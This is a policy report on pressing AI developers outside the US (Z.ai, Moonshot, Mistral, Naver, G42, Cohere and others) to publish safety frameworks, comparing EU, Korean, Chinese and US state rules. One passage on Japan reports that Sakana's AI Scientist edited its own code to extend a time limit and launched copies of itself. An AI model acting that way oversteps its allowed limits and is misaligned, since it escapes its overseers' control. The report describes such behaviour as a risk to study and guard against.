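The report is still an excellent example of what to publish. It identifies the exact version of each model, explains the tests, gives a cut-off date and includes a log of changes since the last edition. A Chinese company could copy that layout for its own models and use the framework's red lines as a first set of thresholds. It would then have most of what METR looks for in a safety framework, without borrowing anything from Anthropic.

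### What companies did in 2026

Several Chinese developers became more careful with their models in the second half of the year, especially about hacking, and some published figures to show it.

#### Z.ai and GLM-5.3

Z.ai kept its promise to stage the release of GLM-5.3. In mid-August it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing and security work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Ding and Anderson confirm in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the company reviewed the model's security, warned organisations about flaws in their systems and released the weights before the end of August.

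Z.ai published hacking scores for GLM-5.3 from two benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench. When CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined GLM-5.2, it noted that Z.ai had reported no such scores for that model. This is a real improvement by one company within a few months.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's delay was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The delay was also defined by a length of time rather than a threshold. Z.ai told the public how long it would wait, but it would be more useful to know which result would have made it wait longer. This would be worth asking the company before its next release.

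#### Moonshot and Kimi

Moonshot began reviewing its Kimi models after researchers got them to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons, according to Mint. But its next published safety results were about hacking. On October 24 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking-related material from the training data.

The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. Few developers anywhere publish such a comparison, which lets readers judge how well the measures worked.

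The filtering didn't work very well. The previous model had scored only 33%, according to Colville in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, so the score rose by 48 points with the filtering and would have risen by 57.5 without it, a reduction of about a sixth. Moonshot's team concluded that better general coding data had also made the model better at hacking.

Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 5. Artificial Analysis rated it the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks and found that it refused none of the questions on safety grounds. On one important benchmark, it scored only three points below Anthropic's Mythos 5.

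Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is the closest any Chinese developer has come to a public threshold, but the limit rises whenever an American company releases a model that is better at hacking. Moonshot would never reach it as long as its models stayed behind the leading one. A fixed limit, such as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without help, would not change when other companies' models improved.

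#### ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba

Concordia AI reported on ByteDance's new safety department, and soon afterward Colville wrote in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the company was expanding its safety testing. The department makes the first step on the ladder of requests easy, since ByteDance could name a contact there this week, but its existence does not mean the company publishes its safety work.

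Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. At a conference in Wuzhen that month, a DeepSeek researcher said the company was considering limits on some capabilities of its models. Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. That gives Alibaba more control over misuse, but outsiders can no longer download the full model and test it themselves, so Alibaba's own reports become more important.

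Commercial caution may explain part of this. In October the government proposed banning exports of AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes or copying itself. Such a ban would give companies a reason to make their models safer but also to withhold alarming results, and readers could not tell from the published scores alone which they were doing.

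#### Still no safety framework

No Chinese company appears to have published a safety framework by early December 2026, though some have documents with similar names. Mint mentions an AI safety framework at Tencent that covers data, algorithms and operations, and principles at Alibaba that include reliability and human oversight. DeepSeek says it tests its models throughout development and recommends human approval for important actions by agents. As Mint describes them, none of these specifies a test result that would stop a release.

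Z.ai is probably the closest to having a safety framework. It signed both sets of commitments, published hacking scores and released a model in stages. In September it wrote a report with Concordia AI on safeguards for open-weight models, which discussed filtering dangerous training data. It could turn this work into a short framework by adding thresholds and a promise to apply the same steps to its next model.

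### Routes to more publication

#### The industry alliance

The AI Industry Alliance could add two sentences to the next version of the commitments, asking each signatory to set thresholds and to publish them. Because the companies would sign together, none would have to go first. Singer notes that the alliance's earlier work has foreshadowed regulation. Its recommendations and joint pledge of 2019 and 2020 became a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

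The alliance has influence because it is close to government, but for the same reason it is unlikely to demand more openness than the ministry wants. Companies can also leave, as DeepSeek's absence from the second round suggests. The alliance should ask for disclosures that include a named model, a number and a date, because a weak clause on "appropriate disclosure" would be worse than none if companies could satisfy it with a page of principles.

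#### National standards

A national standard would apply even to companies that sign no agreements. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which Concordia AI's Brian Tse said would be the world's first of its kind. A May 2026 policy already directs developers to improve how they detect and stop agents that misbehave. In November an official at China's main economic planning agency said the government was speeding up new safety standards.

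Chinese regulators should have little difficulty accepting thresholds, since the 2025 standard for generative AI already has numerical limits. But they may apply them to the wrong risks. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, describes a state-led benchmark that covers risks including data leaks and hallucinations. A mandatory test for hallucinations would not show whether a model helps with biological weapons.

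Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* suggests that officials may give open-weight models their own rules, with tiers based on risk. The draft export controls would also treat models differently, requiring a licence for any model that has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 operations to train, or ranks in the top ten of a major leaderboard. Open release would go through an "automatic" licence, which Colville thinks the government wants mainly for monitoring.

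If that system comes into force, a company will have to apply to the government for a licence before it publishes the weights of its best models. Officials could require the application to include a dangerous-capability test, and require a public summary afterwards. They could just as easily keep the applications secret, or use the licence to favour some companies over others. Anyone with access to the drafting process should press for the public summary now, because Chinese regulation usually has companies report to the government rather than the public.

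#### A frontier safety policy under emergency law

In a paper first published in October 2025, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, recommend that Chinese regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers maintain safety frameworks, which the paper calls "frontier safety policies". It defines a catastrophe as an event that could cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

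The researchers fit this into China's law on emergencies, which has four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. A developer would prepare by setting out its tests, thresholds and safeguards, then monitor by running the tests at set intervals. The researchers compare this to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes.

The political case for safety reporting in China is good. Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response for AI in April 2025, and a national emergency plan from that year lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Officials can adopt reporting as an extension of Chinese law without conceding that an American company had the idea first.

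A serious weakness of the proposal is that a company can maintain a policy without publishing it. The Chinese state also tends to keep information about emergency planning to itself. The proposal could therefore succeed completely and leave foreign readers no better informed, though somewhat safer. Advocates should ask from the start for a public version with the response plans and security details removed.

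New legislation could take a long time. Zhou Hui, one of the legal scholars who have drafted model AI laws, wants the central government to have the power to suspend dangerous AI development. But a comprehensive AI law was not an urgent priority for the legislature in late 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that even the revised Cybersecurity Law, which mentions AI, added no binding duties for developers.

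#### Hong Kong listings

Z.ai and MiniMax have sold shares in Hong Kong, and *China's "Digital Sovereignty" Push Against US Tech; Anthropic's Safety Trap; Kimi-K3 Kerfuffle* (Colville) reports that Moonshot and 01.AI plan to do the same. A listed company has to answer to its investors, who can ask about its public promises. Z.ai is an easy case because its prospectus advertised that it had signed the Seoul commitments. A shareholder could ask at the next annual meeting when the company will publish the framework it promised.

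However, investors mostly want to know what could hurt the share price. A company might satisfy them by warning that misuse of its models could lead to lawsuits, without disclosing how dangerous the models are. Alibaba has been listed in Hong Kong for years and still has no framework. DeepSeek has no immediate plans to list, so this approach would not cover it.

The exchange could do more by asking every listed AI developer to disclose its safety tests or explain why it has none. The rule would work best for Z.ai and MiniMax, whose business is mainly AI, because one model's biology score is unlikely to look important in a conglomerate's accounts.

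#### Foreign customers

Chinese companies do change their products to reassure buyers. China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) reports that Z.ai will let customers of its online platform choose to have none of their data kept, one of the strictest data policies from a major Chinese developer. A large foreign customer negotiating data terms could also ask for test results, which the developer could then publish at almost no extra cost.

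So far, foreign customers seem to worry more about their data than about severe risks. In autumn 2026 the research firm Cohere Labs found that an Alibaba model very occasionally tried to send a line of text to a server in Beijing. Other security companies quickly repeated the tests and concluded that the behaviour was probably an unintended result of training. A model's ability to help make a biological weapon doesn't threaten the company that installs it as directly as a data leak does, so buyers have less reason to ask about it.

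Customers who download free weights have no contract to negotiate, but they can influence the hosting services. These services could display a developer's test results beside each model or mark them as missing.

American customers may also lose what influence they have. Lawfare describes US moves to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are possible. More than 230 technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, have warned against broad restrictions on open models. If the restrictions go ahead, banks, hospitals and governments in the countries that still use the models will be the buyers best placed to ask for test results.

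## Working with developers in Europe, Korea, the Gulf, Canada, Japan and India

Outside China, no single government decides how much AI companies publish, so the most useful pressure varies by company. Mistral has to follow EU law. Naver and Samsung have a new Korean statute to consider, the two Abu Dhabi developers have close ties to their government, and Cohere sells to businesses that can ask questions before they buy. Three of the six (Naver, G42 and Cohere) have already published safety frameworks, but the frameworks have little in common.

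### France: Mistral and the EU Code of Practice

Paris-based Mistral promised in Seoul to produce a safety framework by the February 2025 summit in Paris, but it missed that deadline. The Future of Life Institute still found no framework in June 2026.

The company has also signed the EU Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Mistral and Cohere. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has the same obligations under the EU AI Act and must prove its compliance in some other way.

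#### Which models the safety chapter covers

The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The safety and security chapter is for the few providers whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations. A provider can contest that presumption, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

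Outside estimates put Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, at about twice the limit, though such estimates have been badly wrong about other companies. Mistral's signing of the safety chapter doesn't show that it has a systemic-risk model, because companies without one may also sign, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

#### What the chapter requires

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divide the safety chapter into ten commitments. In outline, a company with a systemic-risk model has to:

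- write a safety framework and review it at least once a year;
- identify the model's systemic risks and test for them;
- decide whether each risk is acceptable before going ahead;
- add safeguards, and protect the weights against the kinds of attacker it has named in advance;
- bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions;
- report on each model, and on serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office.

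Every signatory has to consider four risks, even if it finds some of them inconvenient: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes these four as non-negotiable.

For each risk, the company defines tiers by what a model can do. As METR quotes the code, the tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. Suppose a company sets its first cyberattack tier at breaking into a small firm's network and its second at breaking into a well-defended bank. If a new model can do both, the company has to define a third tier. Many voluntary frameworks do not guarantee that there will always be a tier the model has not reached.

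A company has two days to make an initial incident report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

#### What the public sees

Most of this goes to the AI Office. Signatories send the office their full framework within five business days of approving it, and a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale, with a short extension in some cases. The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is no more dangerous than one already shown to be acceptably safe.

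So Mistral could send EU regulators a thorough framework and still appear to everyone else to have none. That would satisfy the code but not the Seoul commitments, which call for a published framework with limited exceptions. Once the framework exists, publishing a shortened version takes almost no extra work, and anyone approaching Mistral should ask for one.

The French state and Mistral's investors are well placed to ask the company to publish a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute notes that Mistral builds defence applications and presents them as a matter of European sovereignty. A defence ministry that buys the models for that reason could make publication a condition of its next contract. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025 and could also ask for a framework.

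#### What changed in August 2026

The obligations took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes that year as time for providers to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to request documents, run its own tests, demand corrections and issue fines. The Commission can also order a model recalled.

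The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The potential fine is proportionately greater for a company like Mistral than for Google.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had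 not taken part in informal talks. If an answer is inadequate, the office can test the model itself.

The recipients' names are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Mistral received a request about safety or how it replied. The requests should at least mean that a missing framework now has consequences.

#### Chinese developers and the code

The Commission's list of signatories doesn't include any major Chinese developer, Naver, Samsung, G42 or the Technology Innovation Institute. But the AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever its head office is, and a provider from outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there. The Act exempts many open-weight models from some of the paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* names DeepSeek among the companies that the AI Office,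 with 38 extra staff, will monitor.

EU enforcement may be the strongest outside pressure on Chinese companies, at least in theory. Alibaba has a cloud business in Europe and could lose money there. The European Commission could fine DeepSeek or order a European host to remove one of its models, but DeepSeek gives its weights away, so the Commission couldn't retrieve the copies.

The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies choose to measure. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that providers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, which test counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. It proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make companies disclose them without dictating them. This would be especially helpful with companies that are new to reporting. If Mistral and DeepSeek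 both stated that a model had passed its biology tests, readers would need to know whether one of them had stopped testing after an afternoon.

Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Those teams would answer more questions, but a Chinese company is unlikely to agree to it.

### South Korea: Naver, Samsung and the AI Basic Act

#### Naver's two frameworks

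Naver published one of the first safety frameworks outside the United States and Britain (NAVER, 2024). The framework identifies two kinds of risk, loss of control and misuse. It defines loss of control as AI causing the severe disempowerment of the human species. Misuse includes the development of biochemical weapons.

To check for loss of control, Naver would evaluate its frontier models every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. The three-month interval is strict, half the six-month limit in METR's template. The sixfold threshold is harder to apply, because a model that scores 40% on a test can't score six times as much. Naver suggested only that the amount of computing could serve as an indicator. If Naver applies the threshold to compute, a model with five times the compute of the last one could wait for the next quarterly check, whereas METR's template would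 require a full evaluation at four times.

For misuse, Naver's framework sorted systems by purpose and by how much they needed safeguards. Naver would withhold a general-purpose system that needed more safeguards until it had added them, and would never release a special-purpose system with a high need for safeguards. It never said which test results would put a model in either category, so the framework had no threshold for identifying a dangerous model.

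In July 2026 Naver replaced much of this with its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (NAVER, 2026), which covers services such as search and shopping assistants. These services may combine several models, some from other companies.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| What Naver assesses | Its models | Its services |
| Harms covered | Loss of control, and misuse such as biochemical weapons | Threats to life and safety, economic harm and unjust discrimination |
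| When it tests | Every three months, or at a sixfold increase in performance | Before launch and continuously afterwards, with no fixed interval |
| Response to the highest risk | Do not release | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating afterwards |
| Final decision | The board or its risk committee | The board's risk committee |

Naver has a reasonable explanation. Its AI safety policy leader, Song Dae-seop, told a forum in Seoul that the challenge had grown from making one model safe to running services that tens of millions of people use (Lee, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*). A model that is harmless in a recipe search can be risky in a medical service, and testing the model alone would miss the difference.

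For severe risks, though, the new 2026 framework is weaker than the 2024 one. It has no category for loss of control, no testing interval and no rule against releasing a dangerous system. If Naver built a general chatbot on a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, the chatbot would count as a general service with a broad scope, which calls for "safety measures suited to the service context". The 2024 framework would at least have required Naver to hold it back until the safeguards worked.

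METR's December 2025 count of published frameworks lists Naver's framework as having a testing schedule and a condition for halting release. Version 2.0 of that framework has no clear equivalent of either, so a new count might show the same number of frameworks but less reporting on severe risk.

Some of the organisational changes are improvements. Naver opened an AI Safety Center in March 2026 and says it regularly shares its safety work in a progress report. The most useful request to Naver would be a two-page annex on its own models that restores the three-month interval and adds a threshold for biology and hacking. For services that run on another company's model, Naver could link to that developer's test results or say there are none.

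#### Samsung's on-device framework

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers AI that runs on consumer devices. Samsung checks its training data, scores each model on public tests for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and has a team attack the model to find weaknesses. That work has four phases, which are planning, design, testing and maintenance. Developers then choose how to fix any flaw, such as by retraining the model or picking a safer one, before another assessment.

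This process is sensible for a phone assistant, but it includes no threshold for severe risk and no result that would stop a release. Samsung nevertheless says in *AI Ethics*, a page it updated in June 2026, that it fulfilled its "Seoul AI Business Pledge", in part by announcing this framework at the Paris summit. That pledge was separate from the Seoul commitments on frontier AI, which require companies to set thresholds for severe risks.

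Samsung could argue, probably correctly, that small models on phones can't cause mass harm. In that case it should say that it has no frontier model, support that with a few test scores, and promise a fuller framework if it trains one. METR's lower tier would suit it well.

#### What the Korean law requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on January 22, 2026. Its rules for large models apply to AI systems that took at least 10^26 operations to train and meet certain other conditions. The government set the threshold and the other conditions by decree. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

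The law doesn't require the developer to publish those results. The threshold is ten times the European one. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 didn't reach it, so few if any Korean models are likely to. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any fines.

The Act's separate duties for "high-impact" AI have had more influence on Naver. They apply in fields such as health care, energy and hiring, whatever the size of the model. Naver's new framework uses that legal category to define its "special domain", where it applies the strictest checks. The law may have helped to shift the company's attention from what models can do to where people use them, since companies tend to organise their safety work around what regulators will ask about.

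Public money is a more promising way to get companies to report than the fine. The ministry gives computing power to companies that are building a national AI model. In January 2026 it dropped Naver from that project and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. None of the three remaining companies had signed the Seoul commitments, so a campaign aimed only at Korea's two signatories would miss them. The ministry could require any company that uses its chips to publish test results, without amending the law.

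Korea has also shown that it can influence a Chinese developer. In February 2025 DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app there after the privacy regulator raised concerns, and restored them in April after changing its privacy policy. The dispute was about personal data, but it suggests that a regulator with a specific demand and control over the app stores can get a response within weeks.

### The Gulf and Canada

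G42 and Cohere (2025) both published frameworks in time for the Paris summit, but they took nearly opposite views of which risks a framework should cover.

| | G42 | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Biological weapons and cyberattacks | Malware, child abuse material, insecure code and discriminatory results |
| What triggers stronger safeguards | A model that reaches a capability threshold | The likely harm in a customer's particular use |
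| Standard for release | Safeguards that match the model's level of risk | No significant regression from the previous model |
| Outside checks | Annual external reviews | Security testing of major releases, and attack exercises that may include outsiders |
| Who approves | A committee for frontier AI and sensitive uses | The chief scientist, with authority from the chief executive |

#### G42

G42 wrote its framework with help from METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit. The framework assigns each model one of four levels of safeguards against misuse and one of four levels of security. At the lowest security level, G42 sees no significant risk and may release the weights. At higher levels, it adds encryption, requires several people to approve access, and releases the model in phases. G42 may later add thresholds for models that act autonomously or manipulate people.

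The company also promised annual transparency reports, and the first, G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), came out in October 2025. It describes principles, committees and a plan with 23 initiatives. A review committee can halt a project in extreme cases. The executive council above it has terms of reference, and the report describes it as "ready to actively engage", which suggests it had not done much in the eight months since the framework came out.

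Committees matter, but describing them does not replace publishing a system card. To know whether a particular G42 model could help a beginner with biology, a reader needs the name of the model, the test and the score. G42 also said it would have annual external reviews of its compliance. The obvious request is for G42 to publish the first of these, with secrets redacted and the redactions marked.

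Abu Dhabi has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so the leverage over G42 comes from its partners. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. G42 also needs American permission to buy advanced chips, and in November 2025 the US Commerce Department made its approval of one large order conditional on security and reporting requirements. Those conditions were mainly meant to prevent the chips from reaching unauthorised users. The US could make publishing test results a condition of the next licence, though a company that writes a safety report to get chips might understate the risks.

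#### The Technology Innovation Institute

The Technology Innovation Institute is a government-funded research centre in Abu Dhabi that develops the open-weight Falcon models. METR lists it among the Seoul signatories that have not published a framework.

The institute chose to sign the Seoul text, though it may feel that the promise doesn't apply to it. The text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the largest model in the 2025 Falcon-H1 family had 34 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. Still, the lower tier of METR's template would require only a set of cheap tests for each release. Because the institute releases weights, it should publish the scores before it releases the model.

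The institute is perhaps the easiest of the missing signatories to persuade. It belongs to a government that wants Abu Dhabi to be known for responsible AI, and it could adapt the framework that G42, in the same city, has already written.

#### Cohere

Cohere sells language models to businesses, so its framework rates each harm by its likelihood and severity in a customer's setting. For example, Cohere considers a discriminatory summary of a job application both likely and serious. It considers employees unlikely to prompt a model for malware because employers control how staff use their tools.

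The framework addresses catastrophic risk mainly to explain why Cohere does not set thresholds for it. Cohere says the methods for studying these risks are immature. It says research on biological risk looks at access to information, ignores the other steps an attacker must complete, and doesn't systematically compare models with other sources such as the internet. The company prefers to focus on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

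The complaint about methods was fair in early 2025, but the remedy is better tests, such as controlled trials with novices, rather than no tests. Within six months, several leading developers had added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help with biological weapons.

Cohere's standard for release is also weaker than it sounds. Cohere considers a new model ready when tests show no significant regression from the last one. Suppose the old model refuses 95% of requests for malware, and the new one refuses the same share but writes far more effective code in the other 5%. The new model is more dangerous even though its refusal rate hasn't regressed. Small declines could also add up over several releases that each pass the test. A fixed minimum would prevent this.

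Private installations are also hard to monitor for misuse. Cohere lets customers run its models on their own servers, where it has no access to their data or computing environment. This protects confidentiality, but Cohere has to rely on the customer to watch for misuse. Testing before release therefore matters more, as it does with open weights.

Canada has little law to apply, as its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. But in December 2024 the federal government agreed to put up to C$240 million towards computing capacity for Cohere, which gives it a good reason to ask what the company tests for. Business customers can ask too, and Cohere's framework offers them help with extra testing.

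The EU may have more influence on Cohere than Canada does. If Cohere trains a model with systemic risk, the EU code it signed will require it to assess risks from weapons and loss of control, which its framework sets aside. Adding these assessments now would be simpler, while its models are weak enough for the results to be reassuring.

### Japan and India

No Japanese or Indian company signed the Seoul commitments, according to the list in AGORA and the four later additions. The Future of Life Institute's index, which chose most of its nine companies by their rank on a capability leaderboard, includes none from either country. That is decent evidence that neither country had a developer near the frontier in spring 2026, although a leaderboard could miss a model that does well only in Japanese or Hindi.

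Japan has many mid-sized developers. NTT, NEC, SoftBank and Preferred Networks build language models for Japanese business, and Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, works on combining models and automating research. Japan is absent from the Seoul list, but several large Japanese companies publish reports through the OECD under the Hiroshima framework. These reports mostly describe general risk management and rarely resemble a safety framework with thresholds.

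Sakana has shown how useful a candid technical paper can be. In 2024 it disclosed that its AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes them up, had edited its own code to extend a time limit and, in another run, had started copies of itself. Sakana recommended running the system in an isolated environment. Similar behaviour in much stronger models made headlines two years later.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with the government but has no penalties. The government subsidises computing for model developers through its GENIAC programme. As in Korea, it could make test results a condition of the subsidy. Japan's AI Safety Institute could run the tests for companies that lack the staff.

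India's best-known developer is Sarvam AI, based in Bengaluru. In February 2026 it presented a model with 105 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the two trillion at which China's draft export rules would require a licence. BharatGen, a government-backed group led by IIT Bombay, is building models for Indian languages. Some Indian developers signed the commitments announced at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but those commitments did not require a safety framework. India's governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures.

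Neither country's developers need a full framework yet, but they do need a low-effort way to notice when that changes, which the lower tier of METR's template provides. India is well placed to introduce it, because its national AI programme supplies subsidised chips to Sarvam and others and could add the eight benchmarks to the paperwork. Fine-tuned models make this somewhat urgent, because a small company that adapts a strong Chinese open-weight model for Hindi may offer dangerous abilities that it did not create and never tested.

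### How American state laws reach foreign developers

Neither California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, nor New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, exempts foreign companies. Both laws apply mainly to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

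Such a company must write a framework, publish it clearly on its website and comply with it. According to METR's extract from the Californian law, the framework must cover several subjects, including thresholds for catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute cites matching provisions in the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In California, a company must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and smaller developers that cross the compute limit must publish a shorter version.

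| | EU | South Korea | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations, plus other conditions | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| What the public gets | A summary of training data, and summaries of safety documents where necessary | No required safety report | A framework and a report on each new frontier model | A framework and a report on each new frontier model |
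| What only the authorities get | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports | Results of risk management | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports |
| Deadline for most serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No fixed number of days for large models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 30 million won | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

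California and New York require companies to publish the most. Europe's rules cover more models and allow much larger fines, but more of the information companies report stays with the regulator. A company that had to satisfy all of them would do best to write one framework that meets the European standard and publish it as California requires.

#### Which foreign companies would qualify

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Samsung all meet the revenue threshold. The threshold counts the revenue of affiliates under common control, so Alibaba could not avoid it by putting its models in a small subsidiary. Cohere, Mistral and the Chinese start-ups might fall below it in some years.

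The compute threshold excludes more of these companies. Suppose a Chinese company with $10 billion in revenue trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and sells access to it in Los Angeles. California's rules require nothing of it. If the company then spends another 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the rules require a framework. Only the company knows the total, so regulators would have to estimate it or take the company's word.

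Enforcement would also be difficult. A court needs some connection between the company and the state, which is easy to show for a business with a California office and paying customers but much harder for one that has only released model weights online. A $1 million fine would also do little to deter a company as large as Alibaba, which takes in that much revenue about every four minutes.

The laws are more likely to work through reputation, because a company trying to sell to American hospitals will want to avoid having to explain why the state's attorney general is suing it over a missing document.

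#### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

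An executive order can't repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index still used the state laws as reference points for company frameworks.

Even so, the threat gives a foreign company a reason to wait. Little would be lost if Congress replaced the state laws with a federal duty to publish. But if it removed them without a replacement, the United States would lose its main legal requirement to publish a full framework, and American diplomats would have a harder time asking Chinese companies for documents that American companies no longer had to produce.

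### What law adds and what it may cost

Developers have more reason to meet a deadline set by law. Mistral missed the Seoul deadline and faced no penalty beyond bad publicity. If the AI Act requires it to have a framework and it misses the Act's deadline, it risks a fine.

Law can also set a minimum for what companies cover. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists thresholds for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation in the compliance framework but not in the voluntary policy. Both subjects are on the European list of four. Legal duties seem to have widened what this leading company covers, and they would probably add more at a company that covers less to begin with.

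A legal duty also makes it harder for developers to drop promises quietly. A large developer in California must follow its own framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Naver had no such duty when it dropped its testing interval.

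The same rule could encourage vagueness. If a company can be fined for breaking its framework, its lawyers will prefer a framework that is hard to break. California requires large developers to describe their thresholds but not to give numbers, and the Future of Life Institute found that even the leading companies rarely give them. A company like G42, which volunteered specific thresholds when no law required them, might have been less specific if it had risked a fine. The European demand for measurable tiers is a better model.

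Companies may also end up reporting only to regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their security incidents in the summer of 2026 before they told the public, according to Financial Express. That order is sensible while a flaw is unfixed, but a company that has satisfied the regulator may see no reason to inform the public, and hospitals, researchers and other governments would then learn nothing. Laws that require a confidential report should also require a short public version on a fixed date afterwards. Korea could add this requirement to its Act without asking companies for any new tests.

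Some companies will leave a market rather than comply with its rules. Tencent's licence for several of its Hunyuan models excludes the European Union, Britain and South Korea. In 2024 Meta withheld an image-handling model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Withdrawal deprives European users of a product and does little for their safety when anyone can download the weights, since attackers are unlikely to respect the licence. Voluntary reporting doesn't drive companies away, so it is still worth requesting where a company could easily leave. In a market as large as the EU, most companies with paying customers will probably stay and comply.

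## Using the international AI summits to win commitments

A summit host can invite developers from anywhere, while a law applies only to companies that do business where it is in force. Governments have held four international AI summits since 2023, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. Developers signed joint pledges in Seoul and New Delhi, but only the Seoul pledge dealt with severe risks.

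### How a summit produces a pledge

The host government drafts a short text and shows it privately to the companies it wants to sign. Once they agree on the wording, the host announces their names, often with the heads of the companies in the room. Hindustan Times' *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI* reports that in February 2026 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the pledges, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi then posed for a photograph with Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

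Because the talks are private, the public learns which companies signed but not which ones the host asked, so a company risks very little by refusing. When Britain made its request in 2023, the names of the seven companies it asked became public, and all seven eventually published their policies. Those companies already had close ties to London or Washington, so they are only loosely comparable to companies elsewhere. Still, a company has more reason to answer a request that the public knows it received.

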